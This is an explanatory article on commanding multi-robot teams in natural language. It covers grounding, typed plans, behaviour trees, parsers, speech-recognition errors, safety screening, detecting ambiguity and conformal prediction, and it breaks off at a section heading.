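# Commanding robot teams in natural language: task allocation, trajectory changes and the safety of physical execution

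## Commanding a robot team in words: the parts of the problem

A robot team is a set of robots that share a workspace and a command, for instance to move goods through a warehouse or to search a collapsed building. Until recently, directing one took either an engineer to program the robots for the job or a control panel with a fixed menu of missions. Large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to process and produce language, let a person say or type what should happen. The model then translates the words into instructions that the robots' software can execute. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025), the main reason for wanting this is that the people who run robots often have no expertise in robotics.

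Industry has begun to adopt the idea. In June 2026 Amazon announced a new generation of Proteus, its autonomous cart-moving robot, which warehouse employees will direct in conversational language. The older Proteus works at 25 of the company's American fulfilment centres and moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms. Amazon is piloting the new one in its labs and plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon did not explain in the announcement how the software turns an employee's instruction into the robot's movements.

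### What one sentence leaves open

Take an invented warehouse with three carriers, R1, R2 and R3, and a camera robot, R4, which can look at things but not lift them. The operator, meaning the person who gives the command and can stop the robots, types: "Send two robots to bring the pallets to the dock, and stay well away from the gate." A colleague who knew the building would probably just get on with it. Software cannot, because the sentence leaves at least five things open:

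- Which two robots? R4 cannot carry, which still leaves three possible pairs, and R2 may be low on battery.
- Which pallets: every pallet in the building, or the ones the operator happens to be looking at? If there are three, one carrier has to make a second trip.
- Which gate, if the building has more than one?
- How far is "well away"? The software needs a number, and it also needs to know what to measure from. A pallet can stick out well beyond the robot underneath it.
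- For how long does the restriction hold? It might end when the last pallet reaches the dock, or cover the drive back as well. It might or might not bind the two robots that stay behind.

The answers come from different sources. A table of robot abilities shows that R4 cannot lift, and a map shows the gates. No database records what the operator meant by "well away", and a language model that has to fill in a distance will produce one whether or not the operator had that distance in mind.

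Researchers use the word grounding for the work of linking words such as "the gate" to particular objects, places and robot abilities. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave part of it a simple mathematical form in SayCan, a system for a single kitchen robot. The robot has a stock of skills π, each with a short text label ℓ_π such as "find a sponge". For an instruction i, a language model estimates p(ℓ_π | i), the probability that this label is a sensible next step. A separate value function, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), estimates p(c_π | s, ℓ_π), the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state s. SayCan multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product:

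$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

It then adds the chosen label to the model's input and repeats the calculation until the chosen label is "done". In the warehouse, "lift the pallet" would get a high language score for any robot, but for R4 the second factor is close to zero, so the product is too. Ahn and colleagues tested the method on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and report that this grounding nearly doubled performance compared with versions without it.

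The formula helps much less with the gate. Keeping clear of the wrong gate is as feasible as keeping clear of the right one, so the second factor is high for both and only the first can distinguish them. The formula helps mainly with grounding an instruction in what the robot can do, which is a separate problem from grounding it in what the operator meant.

### From the words to the wheels

Between the command and the motion lies a chain of steps. Each takes the previous step's result and makes it more specific.

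| Step | Result | In the warehouse | Usual tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A plan: a machine-readable list of actions, with their order and robots | Carry pallets 1 and 2 to the dock; keep out of a zone around the gate | Language model |
| Task allocation | A decision about which robot does which task | R1 takes pallet 1, R3 takes pallet 2 | Language model, conventional optimiser, or both |
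| Route planning | A route for each robot: the sequence of places it passes through | R1 goes by aisle 2 and the cross-aisle | Conventional search algorithm |
| Timing | A trajectory: a route with times and speeds, often as a string of positions called waypoints | R1 enters the cross-aisle 14 seconds after the start | Conventional planner |
| Motor control | Continual commands to the motors | R1's left wheel turns slightly faster than its right | Conventional controller |

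Real systems often combine the parts in neighbouring rows. For example, a language model may handle interpretation and allocation together by writing one plan that lists the actions and names the robots. Further down the table, most designers separate deciding what the robots should do from working out how they move.

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, call these "two different problems" and built a system for twenty simulated robots that handles them separately. At the top level, a language model turns the command into a typed plan, whose actions and fields must follow a fixed format so that software can accept or reject it. The middle level does multi-agent path finding, which computes routes for several robots so that no two collide. At the bottom level, standard navigation software on each robot follows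 the waypoints. The path finder needs starting points and goals that have already been set, and it cannot check whether those goals match what the operator asked for. If the language model picks the wrong gate to avoid, the path finder will still compute collision-free routes around that gate.

The literature as a whole follows the same pattern. Of the 32 entries in the comparison table of Li and colleagues, 21 use a language model for allocating and planning tasks, six for motion planning and five for low-level action. Li and colleagues judge the models weak at low-level action because it demands precision and quick responses. *CoPlanVLM* (2026), a paper on path planning for two robots, describes in its related-work discussion a common arrangement in which a central planner model breaks a mission into subgoals and assigns each one to a robot with its own local model. It also describes coordinated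 path planning by language models as "largely underexplored". Work on single robot arms similarly separates deciding what to do from carrying out the movement. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the model determines the intent, such as pouring, and a predefined motion template produces the movement after a geometric check.

Designers also put tests between the steps. A plan check is any test that a plan must pass before robots move. If software corrects a plan instead of just rejecting it, the effective plan is the version sent to the robots, which may differ from the one the model wrote. A safety filter works at a lower level, changing a requested motion as little as it can to satisfy safety limits. The last part is the success report, the system's statement that it has carried out the command.

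Tuzov and colleagues distinguish four questions: whether the plan has valid actions and fields, whether its assignments and goals match the meaning of the command, whether the robots can physically pass through the space, and whether the specified events then occurred. Each question covers only part of what the operator cares about, and a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. For example, a correctly formatted warehouse plan can send R1 along a clear route to the dock, where a sensor confirms its arrival, even though R1 is carrying the wrong pallet.

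### What a second robot changes

According to Li and colleagues, several simple, specialised robots can be cheaper than one versatile robot, they can work in parallel, and when one fails the others can often take over its share. But the robots have to be coordinated. A central controller has information about the whole team and can optimise across it, but it becomes a bottleneck as the team grows, and if it fails, all the robots stop. Distributing the decisions among the robots removes this single point of failure but makes agreement harder.

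The basic difficulty is that each robot's plan can be sound on its own but impossible to carry out alongside the others. Suppose R1 has to go east through an aisle one robot wide while R3 has to go west through it. Each route is free of obstacles, so checking the routes separately would find no problem, but if both robots set off at once, they meet in the middle.

Checking combinations takes a lot of computation because there are so many. If the warehouse floor has 200 positions, one carrier can be in 200 places, but three carriers have 200³, or eight million, joint arrangements (fewer once we rule out two robots in the same spot). *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) describes the same growth for robot arms around a table. Each added robot expands the space of joint configurations and makes collision-free motion exponentially harder to find. This is a large part of why systems still use conventional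 planners, which engineers have refined for this search.

Tasks can clash as well as routes. Tuzov and colleagues examined 13 simulated runs in which a language model wrote the plans. In three of them, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup already assigned to another carrier, even though each individual assignment was valid in the plan format. Those three runs still completed their missions, so in that setting the duplicate mainly wasted a robot's time. However, the scoring checked only whether robots reached the right zones, not collision safety.

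A related conflict arose when two carrying tasks shared one drop-off point. Two early runs finished eight of nine tasks. After the researchers added a rule that moves such goals apart (in one run, by 75 centimetres to either side of the original point), three runs finished all nine. The software version and the model's hosting also changed between the earlier and later runs, so the improvement may not be due to the rule. In the warehouse, "bring the pallets to the dock" creates the same conflict because it gives both carriers the same destination, which two pallets cannot occupy.

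### Why a wrong motion is not like a wrong answer

If a chatbot names the wrong gate, the person reading the answer can notice the error and ask again before acting on it. A carrier with the wrong gate in its plan drives there without that check. It is moving a load of several hundred kilograms, and the first person to notice the error may be someone in its path. A new plan can improve what happens next, but it cannot undo an injury or a crushed pallet.

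Ahn and colleagues attribute part of the risk to language models not observing how their output affects any physical process. In their example, someone who has spilled a drink asks for help and the model suggests a vacuum cleaner, in a room that may not have one. Such errors are often less worrying, because the robot has no matching skill and does not move. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, similarly observe that when a model invents the name of a robot function, the mistake is relatively easy to detect because the call typically ends in an execution error. But a call to a real function with the wrong coordinates raises no error, and the robot goes to the wrong place.

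Physical work also has deadlines. In the simulations of Tuzov and colleagues, the language model's share of a mission, including retries and auxiliary calls, took an average of 9.5 seconds with a small model and 31.6 with a large one, and 51.2 with the large model on a longer mission. Li and colleagues cite an older path-finding experiment in which GPT-4 needed 15 to 30 seconds for each step. Such delays matter little before departure, because the robots are standing still. Once they are moving, a carrier at one metre per second covers more than nine metres in 9.5 seconds, and the model's answer may no longer be right when it arrives. Newer models and better hardware will shorten these delays, but avoiding collisions requires a predictable response time, which a large model on a remote server will still not have.

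Doing nothing is usually a good fallback before any robot has moved. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, the system halts a task when it cannot resolve an ambiguity, instead of guessing a target. Halting partway through a task is riskier. If R1 stops with a pallet in the cross-aisle while the software waits for an answer, R3 may be unable to get past.

### The model as designer and as operator

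How much these risks matter depends on when the model does its work. Strobel and colleagues, in their viewpoint article for *Science Robotics*, separate two uses of foundation models, a class that takes in language models and models that also process images. As a designer, the model writes robot behaviour: code for a controller, or a high-level plan. As an operator, it runs alongside the robots. Software puts a robot's sensor readings and messages into the model's prompt and maps the response to an action, such as a call to a function that drives to given coordinates. ("Operator" in this sense is a piece of software, not the person at the keyboard.)

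In the warehouse, a designer model might write a routine for carrying a pallet past a forbidden zone. Engineers would read the code and run it in simulation weeks before any robot used it. An operator model would decide whether R1 should wait, turn back or ask for help when its camera shows a fallen box in aisle 2, and R1 would act on that decision before anyone had time to read it.

The designer's work usually comes first, but Strobel and colleagues also envisage models that write new controllers during a mission. In one proposed workflow, a robot finds a loose bolt, the operator model calls a manipulation function that does not exist, and a designer model writes the function and distributes it to the whole swarm. They acknowledge that this rules out direct human verification, whereas people can inspect code written before deployment. Their compromise is a template that people have examined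 beforehand, with a few parameters left for the model to set. For the gate, this would mean a keep-away routine that engineers have tested for every distance from one to ten metres, with the model supplying only the distance. The model could still supply the wrong distance, but the range of possible errors would be much smaller.

An order typed during a shift falls between these cases. The robots are already on the floor, but the plan is complete before any robot moves, so software or a person can check it first. The system of Tuzov and colleagues supports both uses. One channel turns the operator's command into a plan. Another consults a model when a warning or error comes up, and accepts only a decision to wait, abort or replan.

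Strobel and colleagues offer an argument and a research programme, but no experiment on which use is safer. They write about swarms, which are large groups of mostly simple robots with no central controller. A swarm's designer can program only the individual robots but wants a particular behaviour from the whole group. Roboticists call this gap the micro–macro link problem. A warehouse team under central software has a milder form of it, because one program can track all four robots at once.

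### How the field got here

The early systems are now dated, but current work still builds on their ideas. In 2022, SayCan had a language model choose from a fixed list of skills for one robot. *Code as Policies* (2022) instead had the model write short programs, which could process camera input, call the robot's control functions and include feedback loops. Systems for robot teams followed in 2023. RoCo gave each robot arm its own language-model agent and let the agents discuss who should do what, while *SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) had a model break one instruction into tasks and assign them to robots. The best guide to later work is *Large language models for multi-robot systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of a survey by Li and colleagues. Several of the later systems it describes give the language model a smaller role. One uses the model to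 translate an instruction into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time such as "never enter the gate zone", and passes the result to an off-the-shelf planner. Another, LiP-LLM, uses the model only to produce a list of skills and a graph of which tasks must precede others, then assigns the robots by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

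## Turning the command into a plan that software can check

Before any robot can act on "Send two robots to bring the pallets to the dock, and stay well away from the gate", software has to turn the sentence into a plan that a parser can read. A parser is a program that reads text according to fixed rules and rejects whatever breaks them. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a system for simulated robot swarms that covers every step from command to simulation. The system translates a spoken or typed command into English and screens it for safety. Any word lost at the microphone is also missing from the later steps. A language model then receives the command with a list of permitted actions and generates a plan. The parser checks the plan, and only a plan that passes reaches the simulator.

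### Hearing the command

Speech recognisers often mistranscribe the numbers and names that commands to several robots depend on. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, ran synthetic voice commands for five drones through OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, which wrote "two" as "to" or "too", "four" as "for" and "red" as "read". "Drone" became "drown" or "room", and one "Drone four, zoom" became "Drone person". In the warehouse, "Send two robots" could become "Send to robots", which no longer contains a number.

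Their remedy is to correct the transcript against a short list of things the operator could have meant. A small language model turns the transcript into a record with four fields:

$$c = (i, t, p, k)$$

Here i is one of 13 intents, such as inspect, land or abort, and t is a drone or team from a fixed list. The field p holds any further details, and k is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. The prompt instructs the model to expect a number after "drone", so the model changes "drone too" to "drone two" and lowers k by at least 0.1. Software executes the command if k is above one threshold, asks for confirmation if k is somewhat lower, and asks the operator to repeat the command if k is lower still. Critical commands need confirmation regardless of k. The model sets k itself, so for non-critical commands the safeguard works only if the model lowers k when it makes a correction.

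The correction rules raised the share of commands for which the system got both intent and target right from 51% to 70% in clean audio and from 42% to 63% in noisy audio. The rate of wrongly executed critical commands, such as unintended landings, fell from 32% to 7% in clean audio and from 41% to 15% in noisy audio. These figures would be alarming on a warehouse floor, but they may not apply there because all the voices were synthetic, some clips were hard even for people to understand, and Ameri and colleagues deliberately left the target out of some commands.

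Real speakers did much better in an easier test. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports a mean accuracy of 98% when three people each spoke 30 commands to a system for a single robot arm, with errors only in the longer, multi-step instructions. The system passes on a command only when the speaker ends it with "execute", so an unfinished command cannot start the arm. The command "STOP" halts the arm.

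Vocabulary also affects how reliably software recognizes spoken commands. Ameri and colleagues found that "altitude" was recognized almost perfectly in noise, while "zoom" did worst of all the intents because it is short and sounds like many other words. For the same reasons, "R2" and "R3" are poor names for robots that people will address aloud.

### Translating and screening it

CommandSwarm's speech models transcribe and translate in one step. Majeed and Majid tested two of them on nine European languages and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference translation (1 is a perfect match). Whisper-medium scored 0.50 and took about 5.2 seconds per utterance. SeamlessM4T v2-large scored 0.46 but was slightly ahead on two other similarity measures and took about 4.0 seconds, so they chose it. For typed commands, they chose EuroLLM-9B,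 which scored 0.62 and took about 5.5 seconds. The smaller EuroLLM-1.7B scored 0.02 and took about 52 seconds.

These averages give every word roughly the same weight, but a single word can change the meaning of a robot command. "Stay well by the gate" shares four of its five words with "stay well away from the gate" but means the opposite. Majeed and Majid measured translation and plan generation separately, so their results don't show how often a mistranslation ended up in a plan.

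Next, a safety classifier modelled on the chatbot filter Llama Guard rejects the English command if it is unsafe or outside the system's intended use. Majeed and Majid did not test this classifier separately, so their results don't show how many dangerous commands it would catch or how many harmless ones it would block.

Such a filter may not catch much physical danger. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EMBGuard* that developers first built guardrails to catch toxic content, unsafe advice and attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Physical risk depends on both the action and the scene. In their example, watering a plant is harmless unless a power strip lies underneath it, which the words "water the plant" don't reveal. Likewise, "Bring the pallets to the dock" sounds harmless even when somebody is kneeling on the dock to fix a door. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that GuardAgent,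 a general-purpose guardrail adapted to robots, scored only 33% on average on unsafe instructions whose danger lay in the context. Screening the words can still stop an openly malicious command, but software has to check an ordinary command for danger later, once it knows the actions and the places.

### The list of permitted actions

The prompt for CommandSwarm's language model contains a statement of the model's role, the complete list of actions and conditions it may use, a skeleton of the required format, and the translated command. The list matters most because the model then only has to arrange robot behaviours that engineers have already programmed, and the parser can check the answer against the list.

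A prompt can also tell the model what to do when the command leaves out a detail. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for spacecraft rendezvous, instructs its model to leave unsupported fields unspecified and to return a single JSON object with no prose around it. (JSON is a common text format for named fields and their values.) In the warehouse, the model could then leave the distance for "well away" unspecified instead of making one up. Excluding prose is useful because a single sentence before the plan is enough to make a parser reject it.

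CommandSwarm's parser sorts failures into four kinds: answers that are not in the required format, answers with broken syntax, plans with a missing part, and plans that name an action not on the list. In each case, execution stops and the system returns an error. Other systems ask the model to try again. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that sends the model the original command, its rejected answer and the parser's error message, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the system outputs an empty list of actions, so nothing moves.

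The parser can be stricter when its designers know more about the mission in advance. *GuideFetch* (2026) describes a pair of robot dogs, one guiding while the other fetches an object. Its parser looks up each target in a register of the scene and rejects a plan with an extra action, a missing action, a wrong target or the wrong robot. It can do so because every valid plan for that mission has the same four actions. A warehouse system that accepts any command has no such template to compare the plan with.

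### A typed plan in JSON

Three formats for the plan are common in this literature: a typed plan in JSON, a behaviour tree and program code. (Some systems instead have the model write a planning problem for a solver, or a rule in temporal logic.) In an invented JSON format, and supposing that there are two pallets and that the operator meant the north gate, the example command could become:

```json
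{
  "rules": [
    {"type": "keep_out", "place": "gate_north", "distance_m": 5,
     "robots": ["R1", "R3"], "until": "plan_end"}
  ],
  "tasks": {"parallel": [
    {"action": "carry", "robot": "R1", "object": "pallet_1", "to": "dock"},
    {"action": "carry", "robot": "R3", "object": "pallet_2", "to": "dock"}
  ]}
}
```

A parser can reject this plan if a bracket is missing, if the action is "fetch" when the list has only "carry", if the distance is a word instead of a number, or if the robot is R7. If the parser also has a table of the robots' abilities, it can reject R4 as a carrier. It would still accept the distance of five metres, although the operator never specified it.

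A typed plan can express only what its designers provided for. Tuzov and colleagues' format has four kinds of action: move a set of robots to a set of goals, assemble a formation, disband it, and stay idle, optionally with a reason for escalating. Two containers, sequence and parallel, can hold actions or other containers. None of the four actions is a keep-out rule, so the second half of the warehouse command, the safety instruction, would have no obvious place in such a plan. A model could leave it out and still produce a valid plan for the first half.

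### A behaviour tree

A behaviour tree can also specify what a robot should do when something goes wrong. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, describe how one runs. A periodic signal, the tick, starts at the root and passes down the tree from left to right. Each node that receives it reports success, failure or "still running". At the ends of the branches are action nodes, which make the robot do something, and condition nodes, which test whether something is true. The nodes above them control the order. A sequence works through its children one by one and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback tries its children in turn until one succeeds. A small tree for R1 might look like this:

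```text
Fallback
  Sequence
    Condition: aisle 2 is clear
    Action: carry pallet 1 to the dock by aisle 2
  Action: carry pallet 1 to the dock by aisle 3
```

If aisle 2 is blocked, the condition fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback moves on to aisle 3 without another call to the language model. In the JSON format of Tuzov and colleagues, by contrast, a sequence ends at the first failure and another part of the system has to respond.

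Language models usually write these trees in XML, a text format with nested tags, because standard robot software can run XML trees directly. A parser can check that the tags match, that the tree has a root, and that every action and condition is on the permitted list. These checks do not detect nodes in the wrong order. If the model had put the condition after the first action, the tree would still be valid, and R1 would drive into aisle 2 before checking whether it was clear.

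### Program code

Code can express behaviour that isn't on a predefined list. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents LAN2CB, which combines a behaviour tree with generated Python. A language model first rewrites the mission to fit a template that experts prepared, then works out which tasks depend on which others. It then builds a tree whose nodes have typed fields, including the robots, the regions, the constraints, the condition that ends the task and any trigger that should interrupt it. For each task that is ready to start, the model writes code to move the robots and test the trigger and end condition, using a library of tested functions for generating goals, allocating them to robots and producing motion. When a trigger fires or a task ends, the model updates the tree and writes code for the next step.

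Huang and colleagues ran nine missions five times each with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. LAN2CB completed 93% of the 45 runs with the experts' template and 78% without it. Three missions required motions missing from the library, such as a spiral when the library offered only straight lines, so the model had to write the extra code. It succeeded in 14 of these 15 runs with the template. A system restricted to a list of permitted actions could not have produced a spiral if the list didn't include one. However, the team tested only nine missions, all of its own design.

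But a parser can establish much less about code. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 checks that inspect generated control code without running it. They catch a missing return value, a forbidden import, an attempt to open files, or a variable that keeps hidden state between calls. One of them also raised false alarms about names that the code had properly defined inside nested functions. These checks don't establish where a robot will go, and no algorithm can even determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

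*LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025), on voice control of an industrial robot arm, describes two model errors, only one of which could have been caught by checking the code against the list of robot functions. When asked to press a red button, the model called a function that did not exist, which the check could have caught. When asked to move "back the other way", it wrote code that moved the arm in the wrong direction, but the check would have found nothing wrong with that code.

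Engineers therefore run generated code in simulation before trusting it. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to review each function and repair faults that static checks find, then uses a model that can process video to check a simulated run. The system completed 81% of 1,000 trials across ten group tasks. Ji and colleagues also compared it with two rival methods on six of the tasks, excluding trials in which the rivals' code could not run at all. GenSwarm completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 40% for Code as Policies and 31% for MetaGPT, a system for writing general software. Without the video review, GenSwarm completed 71%, so the review added little.

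### How often the plans pass

Majeed and Majid chose behaviour trees for CommandSwarm and compared eleven open language models with between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters, all compressed to run on modest hardware. The first round used only five scenarios, such as finding a target, approaching it and turning red to signal success. They tested the best three models on 50 unseen examples, then fine-tuned (further trained) one of these, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

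They tested the original and the fine-tuned model on the 50 examples, with zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accepted trees, original | Accepted trees, fine-tuned | BLEU, original | BLEU, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0.267 | 0.663 |
| One | 86% | 92% | 0.765 | 0.805 |
| Two | 94% | 98% | 0.761 | 0.777 |

The main result is the jump from 0% to 72%, which is large enough to trust even with 50 examples. The rise from 94% to 98% is only two more accepted trees and could be chance. A single worked example improved the original model more than fine-tuning without an example did (86% against 72%). Majeed and Majid rightly argue that users should not have to supply examples, but a developer can write two into the prompt once. Fine-tuning matters more where a long prompt would be too slow, or where the last few percent are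 worth the effort. The parser rejected one tree in 50 even with the best combination, so it is still necessary.

### A plan that passes and is wrong

Neither measure in the table shows whether a tree carries out the command. BLEU compares the text of the generated tree with that of a reference tree, so it can give a low score to a tree that produces the same behaviour and a high score to one that differs only in naming "gate_south" instead of "gate_north". BLEU also did not track acceptance, which rose for both versions of the model with a second worked example while BLEU fell slightly. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that BLEU can penalise a tree that reaches the same result in a different way, and that an accepted tree may still have the wrong meaning. They leave running the trees and scoring task success to future work.

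Izzo and colleagues ran their trees on 52 simulated tasks for single robots, and three experts judged whether each tree matched its task description. Their small fine-tuned model, using checks and automatic repairs but no worked example, produced valid trees for all 52 tasks. The experts found three of the trees wrong in meaning, and five tasks failed. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, without those checks, produced valid syntax for 87% of the tasks and completed 71%. It completed 85% when the prompt contained a worked example. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.

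The gap was wider for Huo and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model gave valid JSON for 74% of 66 test commands but exactly matched the reference answer for only 36%. Adding the grammar check and the corrective prompts raised valid answers only slightly, to 76%, but raised exact matches to 48%. Exact matching can be too harsh. Their sample annotation for "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch" lists only the laptop as the thing to bring, so a model that correctly included the book would be marked wrong.

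For the warehouse, here is a plan that the same parser would accept:

```json
{
  "rules": [
    {"type": "keep_out", "place": "gate_south", "distance_m": 0.5,
     "robots": ["R1"], "until": "plan_end"}
  ],
  "tasks": {"parallel": [
    {"action": "carry", "robot": "R1", "object": "pallet_1", "to": "dock"},
    {"action": "carry", "robot": "R3", "object": "pallet_2", "to": "dock"}
  ]}
}
```

Both pallets reach the dock, but the rule protects the wrong gate, half a metre is too close to count as "well away", and R3 can drive anywhere. The plan would still pass a check that only tests whether each value is valid, because the south gate is a real place, 0.5 is a number, and R1 is a robot on the team.

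Tuzov and colleagues recorded a real case of the same kind. An operator asked for simulated robots to form a column, and the model gave the followers positions 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the model placed them to the leader's left and right instead. The second plan had the required numbers in the required fields, so the validator accepted it, and the robots assembled side by side.

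Tightening the format helps with some of these errors. Designers could set a minimum distance of two metres, or require every keep-out rule to cover all the robots that move. They could also require every plan to include a keep-out rule, since a plan without one would otherwise pass too. But then the model would have to name a gate and a distance even when the command mentioned neither.

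## Finding ambiguity and deciding when to ask

When a command doesn't make clear which gate to avoid, the system can look for the answer in its own data, guess, or ask the operator. Asking takes the operator's time, and an operator who has to answer a question about every command gains little over driving the robots by hand. Designers therefore need a way for the system to decide which commands to ask about.

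*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of commands for a kitchen robot, defines an instruction as ambiguous if some step of the plan leaves more than one choice in the robot's surroundings and a wrong choice could have bad consequences. "Pick up the cup" can therefore be ambiguous in a room with two cups, but not in a room with one. For robot teams, the condition about consequences helps rule out unnecessary questions. "Send two robots" doesn't specify which two, but if all three carriers are charged and equally near, any pair will do and asking would waste the operator's time.

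### What can be unclear in a team command

| What is unclear | Example | What a wrong guess can do |
|---|---|---|
| The robots | "Get that robot over there to handle it" | R2 sets off with a nearly empty battery and stops in an aisle with a pallet on top |
| Their number | "Send some robots to the dock" | Too many carriers block the cross-aisle, or too few arrive and the lorry leaves half empty |
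| The object | "Bring the pallet by the door", when there are two | R1 lifts a load that is too heavy for it |
| The place | "Stay away from the gate" | The carriers avoid an unused gate and drive past the one where people walk |
| The distance or speed | "Keep well away", "go slowly" | A carrier passes half a metre from someone, or is going too fast to stop |
| The order | "Clear aisle 2 and bring the pallets" | R3 enters with a load while R1 is still moving boxes out |
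| The end condition | "Keep clear of the gate until we're done" | R1 takes a short cut past the gate on its way back, while somebody is still working there |

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes a chat interface for a robot team. Its language model has no live data on the robots, so when a command refers to "that robot over there", it cannot tell which robot or which place the user means. It asks the user, and the planner receives no new instruction until the user clarifies.

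*Masked IRL* (2025) uses an even shorter example, "Stay away", which leaves out what to stay away from. In that system a person also demonstrates the movement, and a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person's path avoided several objects, the model lists every reading that would explain the detour. (How a robot should turn "well away" into metres is a question for trajectory planning.)

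### Looking for the answer before asking

Robots don't need to ask about some gaps in a command because they already have the missing information. Murata, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge*, worked with home robots that had each learned different rooms. They gave GPT-4 a table of how likely each object was to be in each room, and the model used it to decide which robot should fetch what. It made 47 of 50 assignments correctly, compared with 28 for random assignment and 26 for assignment by common sense alone. The system could also handle "Get ready for a field trip", which doesn't name any objects. A robot can learn where an apple is by driving around the house, but it can't learn the operator's choice of gate that way.

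Ivanova and colleagues make a similar distinction, sorting their kitchen commands by what a good robot should do. The robot should always ask when the answer depends on the user's preference, such as which of two mugs to use for coffee. If common sense gives the answer, as with using the toaster to toast bread, it should act without asking. They also expect a good robot to resolve most safety questions itself, such as finding a plate that can go in the microwave, although they consider a needless question more forgivable there.

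That last rule would be dangerous in the warehouse, where only the operator knows which gate to avoid and people's safety may depend on the answer. It works in the kitchen because anyone could work out the right choice by looking at the plate.

### Asking the model, or comparing its top two answers

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask the model whether the command is clear. The model in the drone system of Ameri and colleagues does something similar by rating its own confidence. However, *CLARA* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text tend to overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands without specific guidance. Targeted questions made the results more consistent and closer to what users wanted, though the work does not yet cover robots moving in real surroundings.

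Several differently worded prompts may detect ambiguity better than one. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) had a model score each command from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous) under five prompts. One asked the model to reason step by step, and the others asked it to look for unclear wording, missing context, an incomplete procedure and danger to the patient. "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" is one of their ambiguous commands. They then used a statistical test to compare each command's average score and the spread of its five scores with those of commands that people had already labelled.

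On 40 test commands, half of them ambiguous, the system correctly classified about 70% as ambiguous or clear with Llama 3.2 11B and 82.5% with Gemma 3 12B. Gemma missed three of the 20 ambiguous commands and wrongly flagged four of the 20 clear ones. Both models found only three of the five commands whose ambiguity could endanger a patient, which is worrying for a safety check, though five is a very small sample. The results by type of ambiguity also don't match the totals. For Llama, they add up to 12 ambiguous commands found, but the overall figure is 16.

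Another method is to ask the user when the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two readings is below a threshold. Suppose the model gives the north gate 0.55, the south gate 0.35 and the loading gate 0.10. The gap is 0.20, so a threshold of 0.25 would lead to a question. But nothing connects that threshold to how often the robots will go wrong. The gap can also mislead when there are many readings. If the top one has 0.40 and six others have 0.10 each, the gap is 0.30 and the system doesn't ask, even though the top reading is more likely wrong than right by the model's own estimate.

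### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction calculates the threshold from past commands whose right reading is known. It returns a set of readings that contains the right one with a probability the designer chooses. For the warehouse it would work like this:

1. Collect calibration commands. Staff take 19 past commands and record what the operator meant by each.
2. Score the model on each one. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right reading. If the right reading got 0.80, the score is 0.20. A high score means the model did badly.
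3. Choose an error allowance α, here 10%, and calculate which score to use. With n calibration commands, its rank is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

4. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest and take the 18th. Suppose it is 0.70. The system will then keep every reading with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.
5. Apply the threshold to the new command. The north gate (0.55) and the south gate (0.35) stay, and the loading gate (0.10) drops out. Two readings remain, so the system asks: "North gate or south gate?"

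If the model had given the north gate 0.80 and the other two no more than 0.15 each, only the north gate would have remained, and the robots could have set off without asking a question.

We can see why this works by ranking the scores. Suppose the new command comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, and we rank the unknown score of its right reading together with their 19 scores. The new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, so the right reading stays in the set. This happens with probability 18/20, or 90%.

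The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model is often confident and wrong, it gets high scores on the calibration commands, which lowers the probability threshold. More readings then stay in, so the system asks more often and takes more of the operator's time.

A lower error allowance requires more calibration data. With a 10% allowance, the formula requires at least nine commands, because with only eight the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The minimum rises to 19 commands for a 5% allowance and 99 for a 1% allowance.

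### What AmbiK found

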